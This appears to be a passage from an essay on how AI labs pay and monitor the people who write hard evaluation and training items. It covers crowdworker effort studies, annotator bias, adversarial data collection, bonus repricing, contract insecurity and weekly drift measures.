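Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers adjust their effort to what reviewers accept. They had 1,134 people check picture descriptions, including some with known answers, and rejected work from anyone whose accuracy on the known ones fell too low. The threshold was 96% for some people and 70% for others, and half of each group could see both the threshold and their own rating. People who knew that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it.

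Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, by contrast, found fewer mistakes when they knew the minimum. The tasks may explain the difference, since it takes little effort to see whether the zebras in a picture have stripes. Checking an answer key takes much more, so expert writers may well learn how little checking they can get away with.

The stability figures also leave out most of the people who started. Only 128 of the 2,179 question writers reached 100 tasks, and those who got tired or bored may have left. The writers who stayed didn't have to write questions that a model would get wrong, and they always had a new picture to write about, whereas a physicist can run out of ideas.

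In one study, workers' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for guessing the overall average for everyone. But those five tasks contained about 70 questions. Five hard test items might take an expert a week to write, and they give the laboratory only five results to judge by.

### When a few people write most of the items

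In all three of Hata and colleagues' datasets, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. A dataset can reflect those workers' personal habits even if they never get careless.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets written by crowdworkers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 writers wrote 24% of the items. The researchers trained BERT to predict who wrote each item, and it identified the most prolific writers of two of the datasets quite reliably. It did much worse on the third, which had about 400,000 items spread more evenly among its writers.

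They then trained BERT to answer the questions and tested it on questions from writers whose work it hadn't seen. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the tests.

To check whether new writers' items were just harder, Geva and colleagues took the five writers with the most items in each dataset and, one writer at a time, moved 10% to 30% of that person's items from the test set to the training set. In the two smaller datasets, BERT's accuracy on the rest of the person's items quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. BERT had therefore scored lower because it hadn't seen how that person wrote, not because the items were especially hard.

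BERT is much smaller than today's models, which may depend less on such habits. But expert projects often rely on even fewer people. The 100 programming tasks from Toptal, for example, came from 17 engineers. If the same specialists write a laboratory's training and test items, a model could score well partly because it has learned their favourite traps. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the two sets and testing the model on items from new writers during collection. Limiting each writer's share of the items would also help.

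Their study used finished datasets, so it can't show whether habits grow stronger over time. Hata and colleagues found a small fall in variety among their workers, which is better evidence that habits do grow stronger.

### Twenty rounds against an improving model

A stronger test model might force writers to drop old tricks and find new ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the longest experiment on this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Mechanical Turk workers wrote statements that did or didn't follow from one of ten short passages. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. Writers in the second and third groups earned a joint bonus.

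Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. The third group fooled its model less and less often as the model improved, while the rate for the unchanging model stayed roughly level. The improving model also drew out more varied writing:

| | No model | Unchanging model | Improving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that passed checking, out of 11,000 | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
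| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Statements written against the unchanging model were about as repetitive as those written with no model. Those written against the improving model varied the most, and their grammar grew more complex from round to round.

Statements written to fool a model also made the best training data after 20 rounds. A model trained on them made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than one trained on ordinary statements, which were written without a model. The ordinary statements had worked better during the first four rounds. Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial questions were poor training data for other tests, but they ran only one round and may have stopped too early to see a benefit. Wallace and colleagues found the benefit only on new statements about the same ten passages. Models trained on each of the three sets did about equally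 well on outside tests. Statements written to fool a model also cost roughly twice as much as ordinary ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about how individual writers change, because a round took only about a day and each group had more than 100 people, who wrote an average of around 100 statements each. Retraining the model on their work also made it more resistant to the exact tricks they had used. But a laboratory's next model may be better in general and still fail on a writer's favourite trick.

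### When the model improves and the pay doesn't

A better test model may encourage variety, but it also lowers what writers earn for the same work. In the earlier example with a $600 joint bonus, suppose a writer spends six careful hours on each item and experts confirm 85% of them. The writer earns $51 an hour on average if models fail 60% of such items, but $25.50 if they fail only 30%.

A careless item takes one hour and still earns $57. This assumes the careless items that get past the experts have wrong answer keys, which a better model will "fail" just as often. If half of those items were sound, and the new model failed half as many of the sound ones, careless work would still earn about $43 an hour.

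A cap of five submissions a week no longer protects the laboratory. If writers could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, a careful one used to be $330 a week better off on the project and is now $435 worse off, while a careless one is still $85 better off. Careless writers become better off under the contract than careful ones once the failure rate for careful items drops below about 50%. Below 47%, a careful writer would earn more elsewhere. The average item can therefore get worse even if no writer becomes lazier, because the careful writers are the ones with a reason to leave.

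### Repricing

The obvious answer is to raise the bonus. These figures keep the five-item cap and the $40 outside wage:

| Careful items that models fail | Bonus that keeps careful pay at $51 an hour | Bonus above which care beats carelessness | The same, if experts confirm only 5% of careless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600 | $482 | $432 |
| 45% | $800 | $696 | $597 |
| 30% | $1,200 | $1,250 | $964 |
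| 20% | $1,800 | $2,667 | $1,633 |

At a failure rate of 30%, doubling the bonus to $1,200 restores the careful writer's pay but raises the careless writer's to $114 an hour. Even with the cap, the careless writer comes out slightly ahead, with $370 a week against $330. At a failure rate of about 11%, no bonus would make care the better choice, because careful and careless items would be equally likely to earn it. If experts confirm 5% of careless items instead of 10%, a $1,200 bonus makes care the better choice again, as the last column shows.

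To set the new price, the laboratory needs to know how much the failure rate has fallen. It can run the new model on a sample of past items that experts confirmed, including those the old model solved, because testing only the items it bought would exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the old model failed 120 out of 200 confirmed items and the new one fails 60. The bonus should then double, although with a sample of that size the right figure could be anywhere between about $990 and $1,525.

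Writers will trust a variable bonus more if the contract contains the formula from the start. Here the bonus would be $360 divided by the failure rate, which gives $600 at 60% and $1,200 at 30%.

### Fixing the model for a batch

The laboratory can also promise to test every item in a batch against the same model, even if it releases a new one in the meantime. A writer halfway through a six-hour item then doesn't lose the bonus because of the release.

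This need not cost the laboratory more than repricing. Suppose it buys 100 items at $600 each and the new model solves half of them. It has spent $60,000 on 50 items that are still hard, or $1,200 each, the same as it would have paid after repricing. But writers have worked under the old odds throughout, and under those odds careful writers earn more than careless ones. Experts should check the 50 remaining items again, because the new model will have removed sound items and left those with wrong answer keys.

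A batch that lasts too long gives writers time to exploit one weakness in the model, and the laboratory gets progressively fewer items that its latest model fails. Wallace and colleagues' results support changing the model between batches. A few weeks per batch is a reasonable compromise, though no experiment has compared different batch lengths.

### Guaranteed minimum pay

A guaranteed minimum income protects writers while the laboratory works out the new price. Suppose the laboratory tops up a careful writer's weekly pay to $1,200, the amount the writer could earn elsewhere in 30 hours. With five submissions a week and a $600 bonus, the top-up costs an average of $122 a week when models fail 60% of careful items, and $511 when they fail only 30%. The rising cost also gives the laboratory a reason to reprice promptly.

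Without conditions, the guarantee would pay a careless writer about $1,205 a week for five hours' work. The laboratory can limit it to weeks in which experts confirm at least three of the five items. A careful writer would then qualify in 97% of weeks and a careless one in less than 1%. Someone could still qualify with five easy textbook exercises, so a reviewer should approve the idea for each item before the writer develops it, as Toptal's reviewers did.

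### Holding back to keep the bar low

Repricing can also go wrong when a laboratory cuts the fee or asks for more because writers are doing well. The *ratchet effect* occurs when people hold back because good work now would raise the standard later. The usual example is the Soviet factory manager who kept output down because planners would raise the next year's quota after a good year.

Suppose a writer earns $400 for each accepted item and produces five in a 40-hour week. The writer then finds a way to cut the time per item from eight hours to five. Producing eight a week would bring in $3,200, but after four weeks the laboratory would notice and cut the fee to $250. The writer could instead keep submitting five a week and take 15 hours off.

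If the writer values an hour at $40, hiding the discovery is worth $1,000 a week. Revealing it is worth $1,600 a week for four weeks and $400 a week after that, so hiding it pays better if the project lasts more than eight weeks. In that case, the laboratory loses three good items a week because the writer expects good work to lead to a pay cut.

The laboratory can solve this by promising not to do that. If it fixes the fee for at least half of the project, the writer in this example has no reason to hide the discovery. It can also base new fees on how models perform on a common set of items, since one writer's output barely affects that performance.

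Reporting on the industry describes rising demands on writers, though it doesn't show them slowing down in response. For a feature in The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data. Nearly all said that vendors asked for more work in less time and for lower pay as projects went on. One retail specialist, whose job was to write tasks that models would fail, had the time allowed for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist then switched off the time-tracking software and asked chatbots how to make the prompts harder.

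Another worker stopped the timer while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after the allowance ran out, for fear of losing the job. The unrecorded work makes the allowance look generous, which gives the vendor a reason to cut it again. The workers Hata and colleagues studied could leave for other tasks when standards rose, but many of the people in Dzieza's feature badly needed the money.

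### Work that may stop tomorrow

The hope of future work can keep people careful, but only if they expect the project to last. Suppose a writer earns $50 an hour for a 30-hour week and could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, so the job is worth an extra $300 a week. A writer who works only 20 of the 30 paid hours gains ten hours, worth $400. If the laboratory has a 10% chance each week of catching this and ending the contract, the writer earns more by being honest only if they expect at least 13 or 14 more weeks of work.

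If the project has a 5% chance of being cancelled each week, the writer can expect another 19 weeks, which is enough for the threat to work. At 10%, the writer can expect only nine, which is too few.

Many projects are far less secure than that. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya had been on a Mercor project for two days when it paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was nearly identical, but she also had to write prompts that defeated the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. In an essay extracted in Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes starting and losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. If those projects ran one after another, they lasted less than two weeks each on average. With two more weeks of work to lose, the writer in the example would risk only $60 on average, for a gain of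 $400.

Large projects can end just as suddenly. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. One contractor had heard that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year. Mercor offered people a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Another contractor told Business Insider that a different project had closed and reopened in similar form at $10 an hour less. In the extract from the screenwriter's essay, Mercor responds that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

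The people who gave these accounts were willing to talk to journalists and may have had worse experiences than most. Some of the work was also basic labelling. But the end of a project isn't always a surprise. According to Dzieza, in a passage quoted by Longreads, a job of this kind lasts until machines can imitate the work, so a project ends sooner if it succeeds.

A vendor could make up for short projects by offering the next one first to people who did well on the last. Katya received another offer within days, so workers have some future with the vendor even when a project closes. That gives them a reason to be careful only if their record carries over to the next project and that project pays no less.

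Alternatively, the laboratory can pay a completion bonus to everyone whose work passes an audit, even if the project is cancelled early. In the example, the bonus would have to be about $4,000 to deter skimping by itself, or $2,000 if the laboratory caught 20% of skimping each week. Someone other than the vendor should hold the money, because workers could lose deferred pay if the vendor winds down, as Sama is doing (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

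### What to track each week

Four measures cover most kinds of drift, but each can change for more than one reason:

| Measure | Change | Possible causes | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers' accuracy on gold items | Falls | Fatigue, skipped checks | Whether it fell for everyone or a few people |
| Time per item | Falls | Practice, shortcuts, AI use, unrecorded hours | Whether experts still confirm as many items |
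| Time per item | Rises | A stronger test model, padded hours | Whether other writers slowed down too |
| Similarity to the writer's earlier items | Rises | One trick, used repeatedly | Whether the trick still reveals anything new |
| Confirmed share of model failures | Falls | Less careful writing, a stronger test model | The share of all submissions that models fail |

The confirmed share is the easiest to misread. Suppose 85% of submissions are sound, models fail 60% of those, and models are marked wrong on 98% of the rest. Experts then confirm 78% of the failures. A stronger model and less careful writers can both lower that figure by about the same amount:

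| | Submissions that models fail | Failures that experts confirm |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66% | 78% |
| Stronger model, which fails 30% of sound items | 40% | 63% |
| Same model, but only 74% of items are sound | 70% | 64% |

A stronger model sharply reduces the number of failures, and the laboratory should then change what it pays for items. Careless writing slightly increases the number, in which case the laboratory should find out whose items have got worse.

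To check for similarity, the laboratory can compare each new item with the closest one the same writer has already submitted, and ask the writer to say in a sentence what makes the new item hard. It can also use Geva and colleagues' method of training a small model to guess who wrote each item. If the guesses become more accurate from month to month, the writers are probably becoming more predictable.

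Time records are useful only if contractors keep them honestly. Using the records to shorten the time allowance will encourage contractors to misreport their time, so the laboratory should promise not to set rates that way.

Most weekly figures are informative only for the project as a whole. The laboratory learns very little from one checker who sees two gold items a week, but thirty such checkers give it 60 results, enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% in most weeks. A writer who submits five items a week is better judged on the past two months.

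Even then, some changes will be due to chance. If the laboratory tracks three measures for each of 50 writers and flags anything two standard deviations worse than usual, it will flag three or four results a week even when nothing has changed. Someone should read a flagged writer's last few items before the laboratory changes that writer's pay.
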